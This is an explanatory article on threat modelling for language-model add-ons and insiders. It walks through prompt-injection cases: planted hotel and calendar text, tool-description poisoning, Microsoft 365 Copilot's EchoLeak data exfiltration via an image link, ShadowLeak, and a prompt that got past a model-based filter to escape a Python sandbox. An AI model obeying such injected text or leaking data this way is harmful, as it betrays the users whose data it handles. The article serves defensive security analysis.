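# Threat modelling for plugins, extensions and insider access in systems built on language models

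## How plugins and other add-ons connect to a language model

Systems built on large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually load add-ons (plugins, extensions, tool servers and packages of instructions), many of them made by outside developers. An add-on starts with access that an outside attacker would have to gain, because it is already in the conversation, on the user's computer, or behind a login that the user has passed. Employees and contractors of the company that runs the system also start with access. In threat modelling, security analysts work out how someone could attack a system and what its builders should do about it, preferably before anything goes wrong. For these systems, analysts must decide how much attention to give add-ons and insiders compared with outside attackers who come through the login page or the input box.

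A language model on its own cannot look anything up or act. When OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, it pointed out that a model learns only from its training data, which may be out of date, and can only output text. That text may contain useful instructions, but another program or the user has to carry them out. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes how, without such a program, the model lists the steps and guesses at conditions it cannot observe, while the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email.

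A host application runs the model, loads add-ons and passes data between the two. ChatGPT, Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code are host applications.

### One request through a plugin

The travel search company Kayak wrote one of the first ChatGPT plugins, and the plugin's files are short enough to follow in full. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023), a study of ChatGPT's plugins, reproduces simplified versions of the files from June 2023. OpenAI has since retired that plugin format, but its successors follow much the same steps.

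Kayak published two files for its plugin, a manifest and an API specification. The manifest holds the plugin's name, login arrangements, contact details, a description for the human user and a description for the model. The description for the model is a single phrase about searching flights, stays and rental cars and recommending destinations within a budget. An API is a set of addresses at which one program accepts requests from another, and the specification lists what Kayak's server can do. One entry is a flight search, with a one-line summary in English and fields to fill in, such as the departure point.

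Once the user has switched the plugin on, ChatGPT copies the description for the model and the list of entries into the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it produces an answer. Suppose the user then asks for a flight from Oslo to Rome on Friday. The model matches the question against the description, chooses the plugin, picks the flight search by its summary and fills in the fields, with Oslo as the origin. The model's output is still text, written as a request. ChatGPT's ordinary software sends the request to Kayak's server, and the request may include data the user never typed, such as a country and state. Kayak's server runs the search with its own code and returns the results, which are added to the context as text. The model then uses them to write the answer the user sees. Apart from occasional steps such as logging in at Kayak, the user and the plugin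 never interact directly.

In conventional software, a programmer decides when one component calls another. With plugins, a language model decides, based on descriptions written in English, so whoever writes a plugin's description influences when it runs. The user may never see that description, because the plugin format kept the description for the model separate from the one for people. Kayak's two descriptions differed only by a full stop, but OpenAI's sample manifest for a to-do list worded them differently. Some products ask the user to confirm a call, as OpenAI required plugins to do for requests that might alter the user's data. For these products, *LLM07*, an entry in the 2023–24 list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), goes too far in saying that the model drives the plugins and the application has no control over the execution.

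In 2026, many add-ons go through this cycle using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a model through the standard. The protocol's *Architecture overview* describes the exchange. The host application requests a list of tools from each connected server, and each tool comes with a name, a description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The host merges the lists into one registry and shows it to the model. When the model picks a tool, the host sends the server a call with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result. In the documentation's example, the call requests the weather in San Francisco in imperial units, and the result is a line of text giving the temperature, wind and humidity.

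A server can also label its own tools, for instance as read-only or destructive. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026), these labels are hints, and a host application must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a server it trusts. A server may add or modify tools after installation, while the host is connected to it, which complicates pinning (fixing an add-on to one reviewed version).

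Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should not be able to read all of it or see into other servers. These principles restrict what a server can read, but they do much less to restrict what it can write, because tool descriptions and replies from different servers can end up in the same model's context.

### Where the code runs and with whose rights

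A language model receives much the same input from every kind of add-on, a description and then perhaps a reply. The user's security depends far more on where the add-on's code runs and whose permissions it has.

In 2023, a ChatGPT plugin ran on its developer's server rather than on the user's computer. It received what ChatGPT sent and could act on any account the user had linked. OpenAI has since discontinued the format. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum, users could not start new conversations with plugins from 19 March 2024 and could continue existing ones only until 9 April.

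Remote MCP servers still work this way. Sentry, a software company, runs its server on its own platform, and that server handles many host applications at once. What the server can see and do for a user depends on the data sent in each call and on the access tokens the user has granted, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorize one service to act on their account at another without sharing the password.

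A local MCP server is a program on the user's own machine, although the list of tools given to the model does not show whether a server is local. Unless the host application confines the server, it runs with the same privileges as the host. A local server advertised as a unit converter could therefore read any file that the host application can read. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires host applications that offer one-click installation to show the exact command and obtain consent before running it. It only recommends running the server in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with few privileges. The protocol cannot enforce either measure. Its specification describes tools as arbitrary code execution and leaves consent and access control to the people who build host applications.

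A skill is a folder containing a text file of directions for some kind of task, often with scripts. Its usual reader is an agent, a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill for filling in PDF forms. At startup the agent receives only the name and description of each installed skill. If a task seems to call for the skill, the agent opens the main file, and may then open further files or run a script that extracts the form's fields. Scripts run wherever the agent runs code, with the same rights the agent has there. A skill without scripts can still lead the agent to act, because the agent follows its directions using tools it already has. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill could direct the agent to send data out, and advises users to read every bundled file of a skill from a less-trusted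 source. The harmful instructions or code may be in a file other than the main one.

Extensions for code editors and browsers are older than language models, but people now use the two together. An extension for Visual Studio Code has the same permissions as the editor itself, according to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, so it can read and write files, make network requests and start other programs. The editor can also connect to MCP servers, so one window may have both kinds of add-on. Browser extensions must declare the permissions they need. According to Google's Chrome documentation, an extension with permission for a given site can insert scripts into that site's pages and monitor network requests. Google lists the warning "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit" for an extension that requests access to every site, including the one where the user talks to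 a chatbot.

By late 2026 the large platforms offer these forms in combination. OpenAI has brought back the word "plugin" for something broader than its 2023 product. Its *Plugin architecture* describes a plugin as a package that can hold skills, an MCP server or both, along with an optional visual interface and hooks, which are commands that run at set points in Codex, the company's coding agent. One directory serves ChatGPT and Codex. A single installation can therefore add a remote service, directions for the model and, if scripts are included, code on the user's machine. Some plugins carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which certifies quality, reliability and usefulness, but OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* cautions that the badge does not replace an organisation's own security review. Members of Enterprise workspaces can use plugins by default, but an administrator must allow them to upload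 plugins or create ones that use MCP servers.

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the company's directory for Claude listed more than 950 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers in July 2026. Claude's apps and coding tool also load skills. Microsoft has adopted the protocol in Foundry, its platform for building agents, and Google has adopted it in its cloud tools. Pickaxe, a software vendor, estimates that about 40 products could load skills by mid-2026, including Google's Gemini CLI and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) report close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits. Automated build systems download such kits repeatedly, so the figure is evidence that developers have built the protocol into a great deal of software, but it doesn't measure how many people use it.

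### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model follows as an instruction even though the text's author had no authority to instruct it. In direct prompt injection, the user types the text. For example, a shop may instruct its assistant not to offer refunds, and a customer may type something that leads the model to drop the rule. In indirect prompt injection, the text is inside material that the model processes for someone other than the text's author, such as a web page, an email or an add-on's response.

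In the travel request, an attacker only needs to write text that the plugin will return. Suppose a hotel owner adds an instruction to a room description telling AI assistants to recommend this hotel over cheaper ones. When the user asks for a room, the travel plugin works as intended and returns the listing, which puts the owner's instruction into the model's context along with the prices. If the model follows the instruction, the user gets bad advice even though neither the user nor the plugin's developer has done anything wrong.

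If a language model is connected only to a search tool, bad advice is about the worst that can happen, but other add-ons can do more harm. OWASP describes a hypothetical case in which an indirect injection uses a code-management plugin to transfer ownership of the user's repositories and lock the user out. The plugin could carry out each of these steps on a legitimate request.

An add-on's developer can also be the attacker and put a malicious instruction in the add-on's description, which is known as tool poisoning. Trail of Bits observes in *Jumping the line* (2025) that the description reaches the model before anyone has called the tool, so requiring the user to approve each call doesn't stop the model from reading it.

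Programmers largely know how to avoid a similar problem in databases, where an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. They send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model instead receives the developer's rules, the user's question, the tool descriptions and the tools' replies in a single stream of text. Developers mark off the parts and train models to give the developer's rules more weight than text from a web page. This training makes models less likely to obey injected text, but it does not guarantee that they will ignore it, so an attacker can keep looking for wordings that work.

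Users sometimes want a model to follow instructions written by a stranger, such as the installation guide on a website or the requests in an email. A blanket rule against obeying anything in fetched material would therefore fail too. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on what the user meant, which often can't be determined from the text alone.

OpenAI's testers found ways to carry out prompt injection through plugins before the 2023 launch. More than three years later, OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* guidance tells plugin developers to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers. It also tells them to check every input, even when the model supplied it, to request only the access they need, and to have a person confirm any irreversible action. These measures limit the harm from injections that succeed.

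### Threat modelling

Practitioners often organise a threat model around four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do enough? Iqbal and colleagues describe threat modelling as a systematic search for a system's vulnerabilities, and say that a useful threat model lists familiar attacks as well as new ones. The people who act on the list may be product managers or language researchers who do not know the familiar attacks.

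Analysts usually answer the first question with a data-flow diagram, which shows the parts of a system, the data that moves between them, and the trust boundaries, where data or control passes between parties that the designer trusts to different degrees. *Threat Modeling LLM Applications* (2023), by the security consultant GTKlondike, includes a diagram with four elements: outside sources of prompts, the model, the functions that the model can call, and private data. A boundary separates the model from each of the other three. The boundary with the outside sources applies in both directions, because anyone who can influence the model's input can also influence its output, so the application should trust the output no more than the input. GTKlondike then checked each boundary against STRIDE, a standard checklist of six kinds of threat (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure,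 denial of service and elevation of privilege), and identified seven weaknesses.

The exercise also shows that the threats an analyst finds depend heavily on how the system is drawn. GTKlondike assumed that prompts from the application's functions come only from internal channels, which is reasonable when the application's developers wrote all the functions themselves. The assumption does not fit a third-party add-on, which is both a function that the model calls and an outside source of text. An analyst who classifies it only as a function will leave out every attack that begins with its description or its reply.

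An attack tree is a way to answer the second question from the attacker's point of view. The attacker's goal is at the root, the ways to reach it branch off below, and each branch divides until its steps are concrete enough to judge. For example, the goal might be to learn a user's travel plans without permission. An attacker could run a travel plugin and keep what the model sends to it, or break into the server of a legitimate plugin. Blocking one of these alternatives leaves the other open. An attacker could also plant an instruction in a hotel listing, but that works only if the model obeys it and has a tool that can send data out. Removing the outgoing tool therefore closes this branch even if the model still obeys.

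Answers to the third question follow from the branches. The builders can drop a feature, restrict it, monitor it, or accept the risk. GTKlondike recommends putting access controls for private data on the data store itself, because the model does not keep track of who is allowed to see which data.

The fourth question requires tests, which usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal was reached. If 20 of 200 injected emails lead an agent to forward a private file, the rate is 10 per cent. The rate depends on whether a team counts a success as soon as the model issues the harmful call or only when the file has left the system. It also depends on whether the attacker used a fixed set of texts or revised them after each failure.

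A low success rate can still mean a high risk when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 1 per cent, a hundred attempts give the attacker a chance of about 63 per cent. Real attempts are seldom independent. A model that resists a text once will often resist it again, so repeating the same text gains the attacker less than the formula suggests. The rate also covers only attacks that somebody has already launched, so it does not measure how many people are trying.

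## What a trust boundary is and where it runs

A trust boundary is the point in a data flow where the designer's trust changes. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives as typical examples the boundaries between the public internet and a private network, between two programs on one computer, and between an ordinary program and the core of the operating system. Calls that cross a trust boundary often need a check on who is calling and what that caller may do. The receiving side may also have to validate the data before trusting it.

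Not all practitioners use the term this way. A post in the forum thread *What's your definition of 'trust boundary'?* cites a survey for 2024–25 in which 72 per cent of organisations used trust boundaries in their threat models. The most common definition, at 64 per cent, was "a grouping of things that share the same level of trust", which describes the area inside the line rather than the line itself. Another contributor defines such an area as a region where people expect some security rule to hold. A call-centre worker who can see customers' social security numbers is inside the region for the rule against disclosing them, wherever the worker's computer is on the network. Under this definition, a component can be inside the region for one rule and outside it for another. This suits add-ons, because a user may trust a calendar plugin with appointments but not with medical records.

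Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries* points out that people use "boundary" for a location, for the policy that should hold there and for the technical system that enforces the policy. A design can have the first two without the third, so a line on a diagram may mark a boundary that nothing enforces. Companies also choose which boundaries they will defend. Shostack + Friends' *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* quotes Crispin Cowan's remark that a "security boundary" at Microsoft has come to mean a trust boundary that the company has robustly defended for a long time.

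A trust boundary is especially hard to enforce inside a language model. MITRE's catalogue of common software weaknesses includes one in which a program mixes trusted and untrusted data in the same structure or message. A model's context mixes them by design, because it is a single stream of text. Training cannot guarantee that the model will keep the two apart, so dependable checks have to run before text enters the context or after the model produces its output.

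### Trusted and trustworthy

Anderson (2020), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, adopts the US National Security Agency's definition: a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Calling a component trusted therefore means that the system is exposed to its failure, and isn't praise as it would be in everyday speech. In Anderson's example, an agency employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy.

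By this definition, a user can make an add-on trusted by installing it, whether or not anyone has examined it. A local MCP server that runs with the host application's privileges can break almost any rule about the files on that computer, so it is trusted with respect to those rules. A code review or a verification badge is evidence that the server is trustworthy, but it doesn't change what the server can access.

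Builders can therefore look for evidence that a trusted component deserves that trust, or they can change the system so that the component no longer has to be trusted. If a unit converter cannot open files, the secrecy of those files does not depend on its author's honesty.

### The perimeter model and zero trust

Many organisations used to rely on one main boundary, around their own network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the weaknesses of this approach. Firewalls and logins kept outsiders out, but anyone who had logged in could reach a broad collection of resources, and an attacker who got through could move from machine to machine with little to stop them. The firewalls were also poor at detecting attacks that began inside, and they could not protect staff at home or services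 in the cloud.

Zero trust is a security approach that treats an organisation's own network as no more trustworthy than any other, on the assumption that an attacker is already present. A request for a resource has to pass a check on the person, program and device behind it, even if it comes from headquarters. Permission for one resource does not carry over to another, and the check should give a component only the access its task needs, a rule known as least privilege.

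Rose and colleagues compare the older arrangement to an airport. Passengers pass one security checkpoint and then mingle with staff and crew in the boarding area, where everyone is trusted to the level of that checkpoint. Rose and colleagues call this area an implicit trust zone. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to people who have already passed it, so zero trust moves the checks closer to what they protect and makes the zone as small as possible.

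More checks take more time and make a system less convenient to use. In a second forum thread, *What makes trust boundaries a challenging concept?*, a contributor describes airports with a security check in front of each gate as "more hellish" than those with one check at the entrance. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defence, and present their principles as an ideal that few will implement in full. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* later documented 19 example systems that the institute built with 24 collaborators.

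An installed add-on, like a passenger in the boarding area, has passed one check, and its descriptions and replies may then enter the model's context without another. Zero trust can improve on this where the add-on makes requests. Rose and colleagues include programs among the parties whose requests need checking, so a designer can give each add-on its own identity and a short list of permissions.

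Identity checks offer less protection against instructions in the text an assistant reads. A check can confirm that an employee's assistant is allowed to read that employee's files, but it will not detect that the assistant may be reading them because of a sentence in a stranger's email.

### The boundaries of a mail assistant

Suppose an employee called Ingrid uses an assistant that can read her mailbox and send mail, and she has installed three add-ons. The calendar plugin is a remote service from an outside developer that can read and change her appointments. The web-search tool belongs to a search company and returns extracts from pages. The notes skill, which a volunteer published online, is a folder containing instructions and a script that runs on Ingrid's computer and files her meeting notes.

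A diagram of Ingrid's assistant needs more trust boundary lines than GTKlondike's general diagram, because different people wrote the three add-ons and others wrote the text that passes through them. The table lists the crossings. The host application carries the data in each case.

| Crossing | What passes | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Host application to model | Standing rules for the assistant | The company that built the assistant |
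| Ingrid to model | Her request | Ingrid, and the author of anything she pastes in |
| Mailbox to model | Emails | Colleagues, customers and anyone else who has her address |
| Calendar plugin to model, on connection | Names and descriptions of its tools | The plugin's developer |
| Model to calendar plugin | A request to read or change appointments | The model |
| Calendar plugin to model, in reply | Appointments | Ingrid, her colleagues and anyone who can send her an invitation |
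| Search tool to model, on connection | Name and description of the tool | The search company |
| Model to search tool | A query | The model, perhaps with words from Ingrid's emails |
| Search tool to model, in reply | Extracts from web pages | The authors of the pages |
| Notes skill to model | A short description, then the full directions | The skill's author |
| Notes skill to Ingrid's computer | A script, which runs when the model chooses | The skill's author |
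| Model to notes folder | New notes | The model |
| Notes folder to model | Saved notes | Ingrid and the model, perhaps with text from emails or web pages |
| Model to mail service | Outgoing emails | The model |
| Model to Ingrid's screen | The answer, with any links and images | The model |

Ingrid's login controls who can type a request in the second row, but strangers can still put text in front of the model through emails, invitations and web pages. The mailbox belongs in two of GTKlondike's groups because it holds private data the assistant should protect and is also an outside source of prompts.

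Where the table lists the model as the author, the text may reflect anything the model has read. A search query can reveal a confidential project to the search company even without an attack. If the model copies an instruction from a web page into the notes folder, it can read that instruction weeks later in a file that appears to be Ingrid's own.

### The sender and the author of a text

The calendar plugin shows why the table's last column matters. The host application can verify that a reply came from the plugin's server, but this check doesn't establish who wrote the title of an appointment. A stranger can put an instruction in an invitation, as the hotel owner did in a room description, and a non-malicious plugin will return it. Approving the plugin is a judgement about its developer, but the stranger's text arrives under the same approval.

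*Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024), a talk drawing on security tests of language-model systems at NVIDIA, defines an attacker as anyone who can get their content into a model's prompt. By that definition, anyone whose text an add-on fetches is a possible attacker. In one case study, the attacker shares a malicious document with the victim without the victim noticing, and the victim's assistant then uses it as a source. Harang suggests limiting the assistant's searches, where possible, to documents that the user or the organisation owns.

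That advice has a drawback, because Ingrid wants her assistant to read invitations from people she has never met. A workable policy for this boundary lets the assistant use a stranger's text as information about the meeting but not follow it as an instruction. A designer who relies on the model to enforce this policy has defined the boundary without securing it.

Ingrid or her company's administrator may read a tool description once, when approving the add-on, but the model receives it again in each new conversation. In July 2023, Iqbal and colleagues observed the effect of one such description in AMZPRO, a ChatGPT plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions. AMZPRO's tool description instructed ChatGPT always to reply in English. When a user with the plugin enabled asked a question in Urdu, ChatGPT answered in English and continued in English for the rest of the session, although it never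 called the plugin.

Nobody was harmed, and the developer may well have meant the rule to apply only to the plugin's own output. In this case, the description still crossed the trust boundary when the host application loaded it. A user's approval at installation covers only the wording at that time, and the user will not know of a later change unless the host application asks for approval again.

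### The model inside its own boundary

Harang argues that the model should always lie within its own security boundary, although an analyst may be inclined to treat it as trusted because the company chose it with some care. He gives two reasons. First, a model writes by repeatedly drawing the next fragment of a word from a range of possibilities. Given enough draws, an unlikely fragment will come up, and the rest of the text then builds on it. Second, input can steer output, which is also the reason for GTKlondike's two-way boundary.

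The first reason has weakened somewhat since 2024, because newer models often catch and correct their own mistakes. The second still applies, and it makes the model hard to classify even if its maker is reputable. While Ingrid's assistant works only from the company's rules and her own words, its output is about as safe as her request. Once it has read a web page, the page's author may have influenced the output. The designer usually cannot know in advance which texts the assistant will read, and so has to plan for the worst of them.

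Harang's practical rule is to build every component that receives the model's output as if it were exposed to the internet. In one system from the talk, a control at that crossing was too weak. The application let users ask questions about a set of data, and the model answered by writing short programs in a restricted form of Python. A preliminary check, also done by a model, was supposed to reject off-topic questions. Harang's colleague Kai Greshake wrote a prompt that got past the check and led the model to write a malicious program, which escaped the Python restrictions and allowed arbitrary commands on the machine. The short-term response was to block the release. For the longer term, Harang recommended running such programs in a short-lived, isolated environment.

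Anderson's definition explains the rule. If the mail service sends whatever the model writes to any address the model supplies, the model is trusted, because its failure can break the company's secrecy policy. Adding a separate program that refuses to send mail to unfamiliar addresses would make the model less trusted in this sense, without changing the model.

### Boundaries between every pair of parties

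Ingrid's diagram shows her point of view, marking what could harm her or her company. In their 2023 study of ChatGPT plugins, Iqbal and colleagues assumed no trust between any of the parties. They treated the user, the platform and the plugin each as a possible attacker and a possible victim, and grouped attacks by pairs of parties. They assumed this because unfamiliar third parties write the plugins and because some parties cannot give guarantees. For example, a platform cannot control what a plugin does with the data it collects.

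The researchers built the list of attacks from known attacks on web, mobile and smart-home platforms, then used attack trees to look for new ones. They checked the list against 268 plugins from OpenAI's store as of 6 June 2023 and a few later ones. They read each plugin's manifest and API specification, installed those that looked capable of an attack, and tested the suspicious functions. When a plugin suggested a new attack or showed that an imagined one was infeasible, they revised the list.

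Each count below is the number of plugins that showed potential for that kind of attack. The researchers listed no plugins for four other attack goals, such as a platform stealing a plugin's data.

| Parties | Attacker's goal | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Manipulate users | 37 |
| Plugin and user | Harvest users' data | 35 |
| Plugin and user | Take over a user's account on another service | 27 |
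| Plugin and user | Take over a user's computer | 2 |
| Plugin and user | Refuse service to users | 2 |
| Plugin and user | Overload a plugin with requests (user as attacker) | 1 |
| Plugin and platform | Take over the model or the chat session | 6 |
| Plugin and platform | Divert or invent a plugin's answers (platform as attacker) | 1 |
| Plugin and platform | Pollute the model's training data | 1 |
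| Plugin and plugin | Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Plugin and plugin | Influence requests to another plugin | 2 |

These numbers count plugins that had the opportunity to do harm, whether or not their developers intended it. The two plugins under "take over a user's computer" managed remote machines, and one asked users for a password or private key. A dishonest developer could have used those credentials to take control, but an honest developer offering the same service would also need some form of access. Iqbal and colleagues thought the platform should support such services without giving users' credentials to strangers. They also found two listings for a plugin called Upskillr with identical code but different hosts. The second host's server did not respond, so they could not tell whether someone had copied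 the plugin maliciously.

Some entries do not require a dishonest party. In the one case under "divert or invent a plugin's answers", ChatGPT returned the same shoes for two shopping plugins. One of the shops sold beauty products and very probably no shoes, and the researchers thought the model had most likely made up that shop's reply.

Competition between plugins had clearer effects. The travel company Expedia instructed ChatGPT, in its plugin's description, to always use the plugin for any travel question. When the researchers installed it alongside two rival travel plugins and asked about travel, ChatGPT sent the questions to Expedia without asking which service the user preferred.

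The researchers did not carry out any attacks. They also chose not to submit a malicious plugin to the store, because it might have harmed real users, so they did not test whether OpenAI's reviewers would have caught one. The study provides evidence that many plugins were in a position to do harm in mid-2023, but not about how many developers intended harm or how many users suffered it.

OpenAI told the researchers that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as the system. Anderson lists six meanings of "system", from a single product to the product together with its staff, customers and other outside users. Vendors tend to use the narrowest meaning, he observes, while businesses need the widest. Most of the potential attacks in the table are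 between plugins and users. OpenAI could discount many of them by considering only its own platform, but users could not exclude them in a similar way.

Iqbal and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the study in 2024. By then OpenAI had moved from plugins to Actions, a similar mechanism inside customised versions of ChatGPT. Its directory now offers packages of skills and MCP servers, so the 2023 counts are not a measure of the risk in any current store.

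### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider use the assistant's access to internal data. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the employee's mailbox, files and chats, and only people inside the organisation can use it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who could not question Copilot and had no access other than being able to email an employee.

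The email's instructions read as if they were meant for the human recipient, and Microsoft's prompt-injection detector did not flag them. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed the instructions. It put sensitive details from its context into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's filter removed outside links from answers but missed this form of link, and the employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. The browser would accept images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses on request, and the data reached the attacker's server through it.

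*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), a report from Aim Security's researchers, calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model draw on trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Microsoft had controls at the points where text entered the model, the answer left it and the browser loaded images, but nothing inside the context reliably separated the stranger's email from the company's files.

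The organisation's perimeter had worked as intended, since companies want to receive email from strangers and this message carried no malicious software. Stricter identity checks would not have helped much either, because Copilot read material the employee was entitled to read, and a permissions check would have approved each access.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both records describe an attack that needs no privileges and no user action. This is true in that the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, but the attack did depend on the employee asking Copilot a question at some point.

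Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a product in use. In a blog post, Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The claim that it was first is safer if limited to thefts that needed no click. The attack is known only as a demonstration. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported that no customers had been affected.

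Researchers found a related flaw, ShadowLeak, that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions could make the agent find sensitive messages and visit an attacker's web address with the data added to it. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains, the request came from the service's own servers rather than the user's browser, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might see no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there was no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

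## Insiders and outsiders: who they are and which is more dangerous

An insider is a person or component that has legitimate access to a system. An outsider has no such access and must either get in or influence an insider. The EchoLeak attacker, who only sent an email, was an outsider throughout.

The definition leaves out motive. A loyal employee and a dishonest one are both insiders, and so are a useful plugin and a malicious one once a user has installed them. Analysts can usually find out what a person or program can access, but rarely what someone intends. An honest employee's mistake can do as much damage as deliberate sabotage.

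As with trust boundaries, whether an attacker is an insider or an outsider depends on what the analyst wants to protect. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model threats to OpenClaw, an agent that takes orders through messaging apps and can run commands on its host computer. One attacker they consider is a "malicious tenant", an authorised user of a shared installation who tries to reach another user's stored memory. The tenant is an insider to the installation but an outsider to the other user's data.

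A thief who logs in with an employee's stolen password is harder to classify. The thief has no legitimate access and so is an outsider by the definition above, but can do whatever the employee could. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) counts such a thief as an insider. This makes sense for estimating damage, which depends on what the thief can reach. An estimate of how likely the attack is should take into account that the thief must first steal the password, and that a better login might prevent the attack.

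### Five actors around one assistant

Five people could cause trouble through Ingrid's assistant. The table shows how far access and motive come apart.

| Actor | Legitimate access | Intends harm | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who publishes a calendar plugin in order to steal data | Yes, once Ingrid installs it | Yes | The plugin's code, descriptions and replies |
| Honest developer whose publishing account someone has taken over | The developer has it, the hijacker does not | Only the hijacker | The same, through the hijacker's updates |
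| Careless developer | Yes | No | The same, with openings for other people |
| Employee of the company that runs the assistant | Yes | Rarely | Standing rules, settings, stored data or logs, depending on the job |
| Stranger who sends Ingrid an invitation | No | Sometimes | The text of the invitation |

The plugin holds the same permissions in all three cases, so the host application cannot tell the developers apart by their access. Limiting those permissions reduces the risk from all three. Better account security helps the honest developer, and code testing helps the careless one, but neither would stop a developer who means to steal. Carelessness is a real risk. Deng and colleagues report that legitimate skills often mishandle their settings and expose passwords or access tokens as they run.

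The stranger controls only a few lines of text, and depends on the assistant to act on them with Ingrid's access.

Published threat models classify insiders and outsiders differently. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call someone who tampers with plugins a "supply-chain adversary", a stranger an "external-content adversary", and a member of staff an "insider or operator". They add that one attacker may move between these positions, for example by starting as an ordinary user and then planting text on a public web page. Deng and colleagues also treat malicious plugins as a supply-chain threat. They assume that the agent's core program, the host computer's operating system and the servers that run the model can be trusted, so their analysis does not cover the staff who maintain them. Jiang and colleagues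 call the developer of an application an insider. A claim that insiders are rare or powerful can therefore be true under one of these schemes and false under another.

### An experiment with both kinds of attacker

Jiang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments to compare an insider with an outsider on the same application. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have replaced, so the rates are of historical interest, but many applications still have the structure they studied.

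A user sends a query, P_U, to a shopping assistant, asking for instance whether to buy bananas or pears. The application picks out the product names, written f(P_U), and looks them up in its own database. The result of the lookup is g(f(P_U)). The application then combines the query and the product information into the prompt that the model will receive:

P_A = α(P_U, g(f(P_U)))

Here α stands for everything the application does to assemble the prompt, including adding a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The model returns a raw answer, R_L, and the application may edit it before the user sees it, which gives R_A = β(R_L). The model provider sees P_A but has no independent copy of what the user typed. The user sees R_A and cannot tell whether the model wrote it.

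The insider in the experiment controls the application and so can change both α and β. The outsider controls only the database, and an honest application copies the outsider's text into P_A. The researchers assumed the user and the model's provider were both honest.

The 50 shopping queries combined five ways of asking for advice with five pairs of everyday products, such as coffee and tea, in both orders. The measure for each attack was its success rate. People and GPT-3.5 judged the responses separately, and the table gives the human judgements. The tests of biased advice used 100 prompts and the tests of toxic content used 50.

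| Goal | Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased advice | None | 2% | 0% |
| Biased advice | Insider adds a sentence to the user's query | 62% | 99% |
| Biased advice | Insider adds a sentence to the system prompt | 97% | 100% |
| Biased advice | Insider has the model rewrite its answer | 83% | 80% |
| Toxic content | None | 0% | 0% |
| Toxic content | Outsider plants openly abusive text in the database | 78% | 88% |
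| Toxic content | Outsider plants a milder insult in the database | 84% | 100% |
| Toxic content | Insider adds a sentence to the system prompt | 100% | 100% |

Ratings by people and by GPT-3.5 differed widely on whether advice was biased, which is partly a matter of opinion. When the insider changed the user's query on GPT-4, people rated 99 per cent of the answers as biased, compared with 67 per cent for GPT-3.5. Their ratings of toxic content were much closer. Milder insults succeeded more often than open abuse, and Jiang and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's restrictions, which blocked some of the openly abusive text.

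The insider also made the assistant invent customer reviews or ask shoppers for personal details in at least 98 per cent of responses on both models. In a test based on a commercial translation program called Bob, an insider's addition to the system prompt led GPT-4 to mistranslate all 100 sample texts.

### Whether the insider was stronger

Jiang and colleagues conclude that insiders are a more effective threat than outsiders because they can fully control the application. The success rates support this for GPT-3.5, where the insider produced toxic content every time and the outsider's better attack did so 84 per cent of the time. On GPT-4, both succeeded every time.

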